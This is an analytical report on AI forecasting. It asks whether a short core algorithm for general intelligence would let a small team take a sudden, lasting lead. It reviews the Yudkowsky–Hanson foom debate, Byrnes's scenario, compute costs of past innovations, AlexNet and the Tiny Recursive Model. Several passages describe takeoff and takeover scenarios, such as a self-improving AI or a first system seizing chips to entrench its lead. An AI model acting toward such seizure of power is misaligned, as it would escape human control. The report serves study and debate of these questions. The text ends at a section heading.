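# Whether a short codebase for general intelligence would let a small team produce a sudden jump in capability

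## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The premise of the short-codebase argument in AI forecasting is that the learning procedure behind a general intelligence would fit in a few thousand, or a few tens of thousands, of lines of code. The conclusion is that a handful of people could write those lines and soon afterwards own a system that outperforms everything the large laboratories have built. If this is right, it weakens any plan for governing AI that relies on watching very large data centres.

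Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives a detailed recent version. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, begins with an older scenario that he associates with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that scenario, a small team with very little hardware builds a program that goes from "unimpressive" to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, mostly by improving itself. (People called this "foom", and Yudkowsky debated it at length with the economist Robin Hanson.) Byrnes's version doesn't require self-improvement and allows zero to two years for the change. He keeps the rest of the scenario, in which a method that almost nobody had taken seriously overtakes the whole industry in a world much like today's. He estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI safety and governance instead expect a fairly smooth path from today's language models.

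Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system far better than people at essentially all of that work.

### Code, weights, data and compute

People who talk about "the code for AGI" can easily confuse several things that cost very different amounts. A toy language model helps to separate them. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a 200-line program in plain Python that trains and runs a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT. Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, says the file contains the full algorithmic content of such a model and that "Everything else is just efficiency."

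The program learns to produce people's names. It goes through a list of 32,000 names letter by letter, each time estimating the probability that each of the 26 letters, or a marker for where a name starts or stops, comes next. It computes these probabilities using 4,192 adjustable numbers, which start out random. After each name, the program measures its error and changes each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

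The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) gives the program's error measure, called the loss, as about 3.3 at the start of training and about 2.37 after 1,000 steps of one name each. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the symbol that actually came next. Since ln 27 is about 3.3, the untrained program does no better than picking blindly among 27 symbols. A loss of 2.37 corresponds to choosing among roughly 11 equally likely symbols, which is enough to produce strings that look vaguely like names. The code does not change during training, so all of the ability the program gains is in the 4,192 numbers that training adjusts.

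So there are four ingredients:

- The core algorithm is the learning rule and architecture from which a system acquires its abilities. Here it takes up most of the 200 lines.
- The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, 4,192 of them in this case.
- The training data are what it learns from, here the list of names.
- Compute is the computing power that training uses up. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication, or else in chips.

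A slightly bigger example shows how little of the cost lies in the code. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes another Karpathy program, about 4,000 lines long. It trains the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. This takes 90 minutes on eight data-centre chips and costs $20. Karpathy estimated that training a small member of the next generation, a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights, would take 300 billion tokens and cost about $2,000. As far as he could recall, the model's design had hardly changed, except that it could take in twice as much text at once.

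A common rule of thumb, that training takes six FLOP per weight per token, explains the difference. By that rule, the GPT-2 run took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP and the GPT-3 run about 6 × 10^20, some 85 times as much, with nearly the same program. The weights also take up far more space than the code. At two bytes each, the 124 million weights of the small GPT-2 fill about 250 megabytes, while 4,000 lines of 40 characters fill 0.16 megabytes.

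The pattern also holds over longer periods. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a far more capable model released almost six years later, and says the two "don't look that different on an algorithmic level". DeepSeek-V3 does have new features, such as a design that activates only part of the network for each token, but Epoch AI doubts that these explain the gap in capability and attributes much of it to better data. Karpathy's remark about efficiency is a fair description of the algorithm, but it leaves out nearly all of the expensive things that make a model useful.

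### Why the algorithm might be short

The usual argument for a short codebase is that the human genome is small, yet it has to carry the design of the brain's learning procedure. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* (2023), John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, puts all of human DNA at under a gigabyte and the brain's share at about 40 megabytes. He concludes that AGI will take "a few tens of thousands of lines of code", which one person could write. Compact programs like Karpathy's are also some evidence for a short codebase. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of machine reasoning, thinks AGI might need fewer than 10,000 lines working on a large knowledge base, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of an interview.

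The genome argument gives only a loose upper bound on the code's length. At 40 characters a line, 40 megabytes is a million lines, far more than Carmack's own figure, so he also has to assume that the genome is coded wastefully (he does say it is "not tightly coded") or that most of the brain's share is inessential. Chollet's version already puts a good deal in the knowledge base, outside the code. But suppose they are right and the core algorithm is that short.

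### The inference, premise by premise

To get from a short algorithm to a small team ahead of everyone, one needs six premises.

1. **The core algorithm is short.**
2. **A few people can find it.** Length says little about this. A short program can be hard to discover, as a short proof can.
3. **They can afford the compute.** Both the final training run and all the failed experiments before it have to fit on hardware within their reach. Byrnes guesses that a single consumer graphics card, the kind people buy for gaming, would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch.
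4. **They need no data, know-how or staff that only large developers have.** Byrnes expects 0 to 30 person-years of work between the first results that look at all like AGI and ASI itself. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on language models, which by his reading has millions of person-years in the same gap.
5. **Capability jumps when the algorithm first works.** On Byrnes's shortest estimate, one training run passes both the point where the method looks relevant and the point of superintelligence, perhaps in the same week.
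6. **They stay ahead long enough for it to matter.** If a rival has the same thing a month later, and a month is too short to do anything decisive with it, the team has started a race without winning it.

The first premise is already true of language models, so they are a good test of how much follows from it. Their algorithm fits in 200 lines that anyone can download, yet the frontier (the most capable systems at a given date, and the few developers that train them) still consists of companies with enormous budgets. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs alone. Short code evidently doesn't imply cheap training. Byrnes would agree, and his case rests on the further claim that the undiscovered algorithm will learn far more from far less compute than language models do. Someone could accept the whole argument about the genome and still reject that claim.

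The premises also depend on one another, which a single probability for the whole argument would hide. If each of the last five had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the conclusion would have about a 17% chance. But if training is very cheap, a few people can run many more experiments, which makes them more likely to find the algorithm. Cheap training also makes it easier for others to copy them, which makes the sixth premise less likely.

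A small team here means at most a few dozen people with at most about 32 H100s, a chip that Nvidia makes for data centres. A university group or a modest start-up could afford that. The definition excludes companies with equally few staff but billions of dollars to spend on chips. Carmack's own venture, Keen Technologies, is near the limit, though the $20 million it had raised when he spoke to Dallas Innovates could buy many more than 32 chips. He told his investors that there was a "non-negligible chance" he would work out some of the important pieces, but said the bet as a whole probably wouldn't succeed.

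### The theft version

People also conclude from short code that whoever copies the code gets the capability. A few thousand lines fit in an email. A thief, a departing employee or a careful reader of a leaked description could obtain the whole algorithm and, on this view, the whole system.

This version doesn't need the second premise, because the thief doesn't have to make the discovery. It still needs the third and fourth to hold for the thief, who must pay for the training run and supply whatever the code leaves out. Someone who steals the weights needs only hardware to run them, since the weights already hold the abilities. The difference is trivial for microgpt, which anyone can retrain in about a minute, but someone who stole only the code for a frontier model would still have to make the system.

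Byrnes essentially accepts the theft version. He thinks that once the new method has been worked out and become known, tens of thousands of actors in many countries will probably be able to train an ASI. That is hard to reconcile with the discoverers having a long lead. He holds both views because he expects the first system to turn a short head start into a lasting advantage, for instance by seizing chips before others do. Without that step, inventors would gain less from being first if their code were easier to steal.

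### Fast progress, a jump and a lead

"Sudden" needs a measure as well. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of technological trends that its staff last revised substantially in 2020, defines a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrives. Take the last record *x*₀ at time *t*₀, the new one *x*₁ at time *t*₁, and the earlier rate of progress *r* per year. The size of the jump is then

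(*x*₁ − *x*₀) / *r* − (*t*₁ − *t*₀).

In the study's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. Now a new device reaches 800. That is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

Under this definition, the same leap counts for less where progress is already fast. Suppose a new algorithm cuts the compute needed for some task a thousandfold overnight. That is a ten-year jump if the requirement had been halving every year. It is a three-year jump, too small to count as even moderate, if the requirement had been falling tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's rough best guess for current AI (with a range from twofold to fiftyfold). The size of a jump also depends on what one measures. According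 to AI Impacts, nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but weak evidence suggests they brought no clear progress in energy per dollar.

A jump in this sense differs from fast progress, which can be steady, and from a lead, which is about who has the technology and for how long. Each of the three has occurred without the others, though stories about small teams tend to include them all.

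Chess programs improved quickly between 1984 and 2018, going from the level of decent club players to far beyond any human. AI Impacts finds no single jump in the best program's rating equal to more than ten years of progress. The top spot changed hands many times over the period.

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message. It broke down within weeks, and messages travelled by ship again until a new cable began working in 1866. The jump therefore brought neither continuing progress nor a lead for the people who had laid the cable.

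Particle physics is an example of a lead without a sudden jump in capability. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, has held the record for collision energy since 2009, mainly because nobody else has paid for a bigger machine. But AI Impacts finds no jump of more than ten years' progress in the energy that accelerators reach, and the energy of CERN's collisions less than doubled between 2010 and 2022.

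AI laboratories have so far found it hard to keep a lead that rests on an idea alone. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that OpenAI released an image generator, then Google did, then Facebook, and that each company could reproduce the others' work within a couple of months. He said this was because they all hire from the same pool of academic researchers.

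## Few insights or many in the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate

When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated foom on their shared blog in late 2008, they were already arguing about whether a few people could find the key ideas and then stay ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and adds later material, including the transcript of a live 2011 debate at Jane Street, a trading firm.

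Yudkowsky expected that an AI inside one project would one day gain capability within weeks or hours, while everyone else stayed roughly where they were. He added that his argument would work just as well if the gain took two years. Most of his critics disputed the speed, but Hanson, as Yudkowsky noted, disputed that the gain would be local. Hanson thought that machine intelligence could make the whole economy grow far faster, but he doubted that one small project would capture the growth. The motion at their Jane Street debate concerned whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger part of the world than the first farmers or the first industrialists had.

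### Architecture and content

Yudkowsky and Hanson both used "architecture" for the general design of a mind, which is close to what this report calls the core algorithm, and "content" for everything the mind knows, including facts, skills, routines and strategies. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly about architecture and that "Architecture is mostly about deep insights". By an insight he meant a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. His main example of an architectural insight was the Bayes net, a way of reasoning about causes and probabilities with a graph.

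In the debate at Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would require about ten more insights the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's. He compared what Pearl's book on probabilistic reasoning had explained with what an encyclopedia of cognitive science left unexplained. He said the number was "Definitely not one. Not a thousand," but admitted that this was more a sense he had from reading than something he could quantify.

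Yudkowsky had two supporting arguments: the small genome, which he used much as Carmack does, and a comparison between chimpanzees and people. Chimps have nearly the same brain areas as people, and evolution has had little time to build complex new machinery in the five million years since the two lines split. Yet chimps play no part in the economy, and there is no branch of science in which they do better than people because they have had longer to accumulate relevant content. A modest difference in architecture seems to account for the entire human advantage.

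Yudkowsky's scenario of a small project follows from this. He said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In the transcript that he and Hanson published, he describes an AI team much like the hopeful ones of 2011. Its members "manage to acquire some new deep insights" which, together with what other scientists have published, "let them go down into their basement and work in it for a while" and create an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

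Hanson thought minds were more like cities. The land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 because of the people there and what they could do for one another, and no one fully understood how the city worked. If somebody laid out a better street plan in the desert, hardly anyone would move there. A city works well mostly because people have got many details right, and Hanson thought a mind was powerful for the same reason.

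Hanson also read the chimpanzee case differently from Yudkowsky. He granted that something happened to humans, perhaps language, and that it may have been architectural, but he argued that most of what people can do today came afterwards, from a very long accumulation of culture. If some people with improved brain architecture were left in a forest, he argued, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them. On this reading, the comparison with chimps shows that the right architecture is necessary. It gives much weaker support to the idea that architecture is enough, since people with modern brains spent tens of thousands of years making stone tools.

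Hanson's favourite historical case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It seemed an excellent candidate for a small group that would pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have saved them, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community". Yudkowsky attributed the failure to weak feedback, because better tools did too little to improve the people making them. He thought an AI that rewrites its own design would not have this limit.

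### Why lumpiness matters

Early in the debate, Hanson listed conditions under which the best competitor ends up far ahead of the others. One was "lumpy design," meaning that a product's quality varies more between competitors the more it depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. In this sense, the lumpiness of progress is the share of total progress that a single innovation supplies.

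A toy calculation shows how much the number of insights matters. Suppose AGI requires methods a million times more efficient than today's, and *n* equally valuable insights provide that gain. Each insight then multiplies efficiency by 10^(6/*n*). Suppose also that two rival projects work in secret, each with an even chance of finding any given insight. The typical gap between them, one standard deviation, is √(*n*/2) insights.

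If ten insights produce the whole gain, each is worth a factor of four, and a typical gap of 2.2 insights puts the leader about 22 times ahead. If the same gain takes a thousand insights, each is worth 1.4%, and a typical gap of 22 insights puts the leader only about 1.4 times ahead. These figures assume projects of equal strength. A dozen people might be lucky enough to find several of ten insights before a large company does, but they won't find several hundred of a thousand by luck.

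The calculation assumes that projects keep their insights secret, which was the other half of the disagreement. If the projects publish or copy each other, the gap closes however lumpy the insights are. Hanson thought that leaks explained why those who went first gained a smaller advantage in each major transition in history. The first humans displaced all their rivals, who could learn little from them. Early farming spread about equally through farmers taking land and neighbours copying them. Industry gave Edinburgh and northern Europe a more limited advantage, because by then people could copy more easily and the leading regions depended on a wider economy.

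Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of conditions but thought AI projects gained little of value from each other. He compared them to species, whose members share genes only with each other. Each team wrote its own code and used hardly any of what another team's system had learned. So the small project in his scenario needed both big insights and rivals who couldn't quickly absorb them.

Hanson thought the sizes of insights probably followed something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones, so he and Yudkowsky differed about how much of the total the largest ones supply. Yudkowsky first said ten insights, then suggested a few minutes later that one or two might be enough for the box in the basement to win. Hanson replied that a machine that starts out knowing hardly anything would need a series of powerful architectural improvements to overtake the world, all within easy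 reach and all missed by everybody else.

### Cyc, Hanson's test case

Hanson could point to a real project, Cyc, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started after building Eurisko in the 1980s. Yudkowsky called Eurisko possibly the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made. Lenat concluded from it that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, so with Cyc he set out to write down common knowledge by hand in a logical notation. For example, the fact that Paris is the capital of France becomes a symbol for Paris linked to a symbol for France by a third symbol, for "is the capital of". Lenat hoped that with enough such entries, a system could begin to read and learn for itself.

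In his post "I Heart Cyc", Hanson found this reasonable and praised the knowledge base for its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He also saw that if architecture is overrated, a sudden leap by one project with a better architecture is less plausible. He made a testable prediction that serious AI projects ought to want to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot matters anywhere near as much as Lenat thought.

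Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name inside a system with a random string and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play as well as before. Cyc, apart from some simple mathematics, would be left with meaningless symbols pointing at other meaningless symbols. He said he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon. Hanson answered that the test was a bad one, because scrambling every word a person speaks or hears would also destroy that person's ability to converse.

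Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Language models now answer questions and read documents, as Lenat wanted a mature Cyc to do, and they learned to do so from ordinary text without needing Cyc's database. By 2011 Hanson had acknowledged that Lenat might have collected too little content, collected the wrong content, or put it in the wrong format.

This result counts against writing knowledge down by hand, since a short program turned out to be a far better way to get knowledge into a system. It is much weaker evidence against Hanson's broader view that a capable mind needs an enormous amount of content, because a language model takes in a large part of everything people have written.

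### Scoring the two against language models

Yudkowsky's view has held up best on architecture. The transformer, a fairly simple design, learns to translate, write programs and discuss law by predicting the next word fragment, without a hand-built part for each skill. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that reality had come out "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the line between himself and Hanson. Even he had expected general abilities to require more architectural complexity. He also said that on Hanson's view a model as broad as GPT-3 shouldn't have existed, because each skill should have needed its own training.

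That is a fair criticism of Hanson, though Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction was less exact than he later made it sound. He had predicted few insights and broad abilities, neither of which is quite the same as a simple design. A rocket, for example, depends on a few physical principles but has a great many parts. He also had in mind insights like Pearl's, which would give a better theory of what reasoning is, but the system that arrived was a plain neural network with more data and much more computing power.

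Yudkowsky conceded part of this in the same remarks. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how quickly such systems improve with more compute. He could now imagine somebody scaling a system up to human level and somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement, the process he had told Hanson would make fast gains possible. He concluded that capability could rise quickly well before any foom, and that people might live for a while with AGI that was not yet superintelligent.

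The concession makes fast progress more plausible but weakens the case for a small team taking the lead. If capability rises when developers spend more on training, the developers with the most to spend will reach a given level of capability first. Byrnes revives the small-team view, but he avoids this problem only by supposing a different algorithm that would not need training on that scale.

Hanson better anticipated the importance of existing human knowledge. At Jane Street he said that a box in a basement would stay far behind humanity unless it could inherit what people already know. Training on human writing provides a way to do that. In 2008 Yudkowsky allowed for "a huge pool of e-data", but he thought a small group of programmer-teachers would be enough to begin with.

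Yudkowsky's best counterexample came in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without seeing any human games, and played better than earlier versions that had learned from them. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to get good quickly without much content. I think his reply holds up. The rules of Go are complete, so a program can generate as much experience as it needs by playing itself, but medicine and running a company have no such rulebook. Developers now also give language models a lot of practice on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, but only after training them on an enormous amount of human text.

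Yudkowsky's position looks worst on compute. He estimated in 2008 that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer of that year, and perhaps on one from 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that successes come when hardware is cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which describes well how neural networks took over in the following years. Yudkowsky has since answered that researchers use so much compute because they don't know how to do better, and that this is a fact about the researchers more than about computer science. The record of language models can't refute that, but the low-compute route he described is still a conjecture, while the high-compute route exists.

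Hanson was also closer than Yudkowsky to being right about how easily AI projects would share improvements. He expected AI designs to converge, as steam cars and other early designs gave way to one standard kind of car, and he thought this would make improvements easier to share. Researchers have largely settled on the transformer, and a better way of training one usually helps everyone who trains them. Google's researchers published the design in 2017, and OpenAI, a competitor, built the GPT series on it.

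What a model has learned is harder to transfer to another model. Yudkowsky had warned that two AIs that learned separately would have thoughts "written in a different language", and nobody routinely merges the weights of language models that different companies trained from scratch. A developer can still train its own model on another model's answers, which transfers some of what that model learned.

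Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed most about how many insights general intelligence would require. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes rather than a few big ones, which sounds like Hanson's Engelbart post. One reply is that Altman was describing the engineers' work, and that a count of changes doesn't measure what each one contributed. Perhaps most of the gain came from a much larger training run, and the hundreds of small fixes kept that run going. The first system to reach a new level also often includes clumsy workarounds that later versions drop.

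Lumpiness depends on each advance's share of total progress, so both descriptions of GPT-4 could be true. But if the rejoinder is correct, the one big lump in recent progress was scale, which a small team could not have afforded.

### A simple design built by large companies

Yudkowsky thought that if general intelligence needed only a few insights, a few people could build it, because nothing else was scarce. The hardware was ordinary, and a handful of teachers could supply the early data. The design of language models turned out even simpler than he expected, but the organisations that build the best ones are among the most expensive ventures in the world.

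This only partly vindicates Hanson. He leaned towards the view that people would have to build up an AI's skills separately, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that he expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has moved much faster than brain uploading. According to the essay, this has made Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008, and Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), has taken over the case for gradual progress.

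In his 2022 list *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky understands how research fields work and gives two examples. One is "incorrectly predicting" that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson. The other is Yudkowsky's stated opinion that "real AI" would probably come out of a small team and not a big industry, for which Christiano cites the page with the basement passage. People often cite him as saying that the small-team prediction failed, but his wording is less definite, since he uses "incorrectly" only for the Higgs prediction.

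Read strictly, "incorrectly" applies only to the Higgs boson. Byrnes at first reported that the sentence called the small-team view a failed prediction. After a reader objected, he revised this to say that Christiano was using the view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement, which seems right to me given where the sentence appears. In another discussion, Christiano wrote more bluntly that AI projects had become billion-dollar projects, and that the idea of nine people using AI to seize the world seemed to him even less likely, and crazier, than it had at the time of the debate.

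The evidence so far counts against the prediction in the basement passage. Someone who believed it in 2011 would have expected small groups with good ideas to be at or near the frontier by now, and would not have expected the leading companies to compete over chips and data centres. But it would be too strong to say the prediction has failed. The passage describes what Yudkowsky and his colleagues tended to picture, without giving a date or probability, and nobody can settle a prediction about who builds AGI first until someone has built it.

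Some people who still find the small-team view plausible now imagine a different mechanism, in which a few very able people use AI tools so well that they outperform a much larger organisation. This is closer to the scenario Hanson used to open the debate, in which an imaginary company called UberTool keeps its improving tools to itself until it can take over most industries. Hanson thought UberTool was unlikely to succeed, even though it kept its tools private. Today's AI companies sell theirs, so a small team's larger rivals can buy the same help.

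## Whether a short algorithm can be found by a few people

To see how little an algorithm's length says about the difficulty of finding it, imagine somebody searching for it without any clues.

There are 2^*n* possible programs of *n* bits, so a blind search may take up to 2^*n* tries. At eight bits per character, ten characters of code is 80 bits, which allows about 10^24 possible programs. A computer that tested a billion programs a second would need about 38 million years to try them all. Karpathy's 200-line microgpt, at 40 characters a line, is 800 times as long as that ten-character program.

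Length gives only an upper limit on the number of tries, because many different programs do the same job, such as those that differ only in variable names. If *K* of the candidates work, a random search takes about 2^*n*/*K* tries on average. But testing a learning algorithm takes far longer than a billionth of a second, because it requires training a system and seeing what it learns. A small team with 32 H100s that gave each candidate one chip for one hour could test about 280,000 candidates a year, or roughly 2^18, which is enough to search blindly through a little over two characters of code.

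### What guidance does to the search

Real researchers have clues, and any fact that rules out half of the remaining candidates halves the work. Partial success helps even more. If each correct character made the system measurably better, somebody could find the ten-character program one character at a time, in at most 10 × 256 = 2,560 tries instead of 10^24.

Theory sometimes provides this kind of help. With calculus, a programmer can work out which way to change each weight in a network instead of trying changes at random. Neuroscience has helped less so far. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the human cortex as a largely uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units, and takes it as proof that an undiscovered algorithm of the right kind exists. He also says that nobody knows how it works. Dozens of theories disagree about what the six or so layers in each unit do,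 and they have produced only toy simulations.

Critics object that if a far better algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes answers that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has long carried a million-dollar prize, yet its proof could still turn out to be short. Many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to discover. He adds that researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but names a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

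This answers the objection well but gives little support to the second premise. If the algorithm is so hard to find that everyone has missed it so far, it will be hard for the next small team to find too. The team would also have to test a learning algorithm by training a model with it, whereas a mathematician can check a short proof by reading it.

Byrnes's scenario also makes the search harder. If the new method looked irrelevant until it was very little work away from ASI, researchers would see little sign of partial success for most of the search, which brings them closer to the blind case. This would also hurt large companies, because running more experiments helps less when the results don't show who is getting closer. A small team's chances would improve relative to Google's, but everyone would be less likely to find the algorithm soon.

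### What earlier discoveries cost

Past discoveries give some idea of how much hardware a guided search needs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from text. All of them were used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading models whose weights anyone can download. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and he wanted to know whether legal limits on compute would slow this kind of research.

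For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including the side experiments. He also recorded the peak speed of the hardware. The table gives seven of his entries and uses his figure of 10^15 operations a second for an H100.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the reported experiments | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
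| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable size | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes part of the transformer with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Avoids storing the same data on every chip | Negligible | 50 |
| Tensor parallelism (2019) | Splits each layer of a network across chips | 7 × 10^22 | 64 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Set the best balance of model size and data | 1.05 × 10^23 | Not given |
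| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not given |

The eight researchers who introduced the transformer used little compute. They trained all their models on one machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia chip, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat every experiment in their paper in about 28 hours. The experiments took less than six times the compute of Karpathy's $20 GPT-2 run.

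Barnett then worked out how many of the 36 innovations could have been developed under various limits. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, and so would a cap on total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The hardware result is less certain because Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 of the 36. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers could check that the answers were as good without training a whole model, though some of the nine needed dozens or hundreds of chips to test.

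A team with 32 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 4 × 10^23 operations a year, slightly more than the most compute-intensive entry in the catalogue used. So the team could repeat the reported experiments for any one of the innovations within a year, if speed were the only constraint. Of the 23 innovations with hardware figures, 17 used hardware no faster in total than 32 H100s. The other six are all methods for spreading a training run over many chips, which a team wouldn't need if its algorithm took very little compute.

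The trend is worse for small teams. Excluding the nine negligible cases, the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5 times a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the compute that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3 times a year. At those rates, the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation nearly doubles every year. Barnett calculates that if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 10^24 operations and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. Part of this growth is probably due to researchers using the chips they have, whether or not they need them all.

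Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so his totals leave out failed experiments and the earlier research that each paper built on. They also leave out the later tests, often by other people, that many innovations needed to show that they still worked in much larger models. On the other hand, the researchers mostly had plenty of hardware and could probably have managed with less. The totals are therefore a lower bound on the computing power the researchers used, but the discoveries might have required less.

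Six of the 36 papers have only one or two authors, which looks somewhat encouraging for a small team. Noam Shazeer wrote the paper on SwiGLU, a component of Llama 3, alone, but he also co-wrote the transformer paper with seven others. Barnett attributes 29 of the innovations to industry and seven to universities. Each innovation is also only one part of a working system, so a better way to normalise the numbers in a transformer, for example, is of little use without a transformer.

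### AlexNet

The best historical support for the second premise is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards.

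The three entered that year's ImageNet contest, which counted an answer as wrong if the correct label wasn't among a program's five best guesses. Their entry averaged the predictions of seven networks and had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry. Within a few years, nearly everyone working on image recognition had switched to neural networks.

The Toronto team showed that three people with cheap hardware can overtake a field, but they relied heavily on other people's work. Researchers had been developing convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, since the 1980s, and the basic training method was just as old. Another group had built ImageNet, using many online workers to label the photographs. The Toronto team mostly combined known ideas in a larger network than usual, with very fast code for gaming cards and some tricks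 that improved training.

AlexNet could only label photographs, but its approach turned out to be very general. The three researchers who built it wrote that faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. They were right, and this helped the organisations that could afford more of both. Google bought their company in 2013, and a Google team won the 2014 contest with an error rate of 6.7%.

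### The Tiny Recursive Model

In 2025, one researcher's small program outscored some very large language models on Chollet's ARC puzzles, a result closer to what people hope for from a short core algorithm. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the second grid follows from the first by some rule, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People with no training can solve them. The puzzles come in an original set, ARC-AGI-1, and a harder one, ARC-AGI-2.

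*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The paper's only author works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal. The model has 7 million weights, and training it on the ARC puzzles took around three days on four H100s.

TRM starts with a rough answer and improves it repeatedly. Besides the puzzle and the current answer, the network keeps a set of numbers that work like notes. It updates the notes six times and then revises the answer once. Three of these rounds make up one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every step and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve an answer from whatever point it has reached.

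On the public test puzzles, TRM solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion weights, scored 15.8% and 1.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%. Another language model of the time, xAI's Grok 4, did better than TRM, with 66.7% and 16.0%. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs a yearly contest on the puzzles, retrained TRM from the published code and got slightly lower scores of 40% and 6.2%.

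Jolicoeur-Martineau was the only author, but she built on other people's very recent work. In June 2025 Sapient, a Singapore company, had published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which used two networks and 27 million weights. Its design drew on ideas about how the brain works at different speeds. The paper attracted a lot of attention, so ARC Prize ran its own tests. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of HRM. Most of the benefit came from the outer loop, in which the model repeatedly corrects its answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau cited this analysis, kept the loop and simplified much of the rest.

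She also used standard parts. HRM's networks were small transformers with RMSNorm, SwiGLU and a common method for marking positions, and she trained her models with the popular AdamW procedure. All five are in Barnett's catalogue.

Her experiments are a good example of guided search because she could measure the effect of many of her changes. Her tests on hard Sudoku puzzles generally took less than 36 hours on a single chip. Sending corrections back through a whole round, instead of only its last steps, raised accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%. Using one network instead of two added five points. She also listed several ideas that failed, and wrote that she had no theory of why recursion helps so much.

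### How general the small model is

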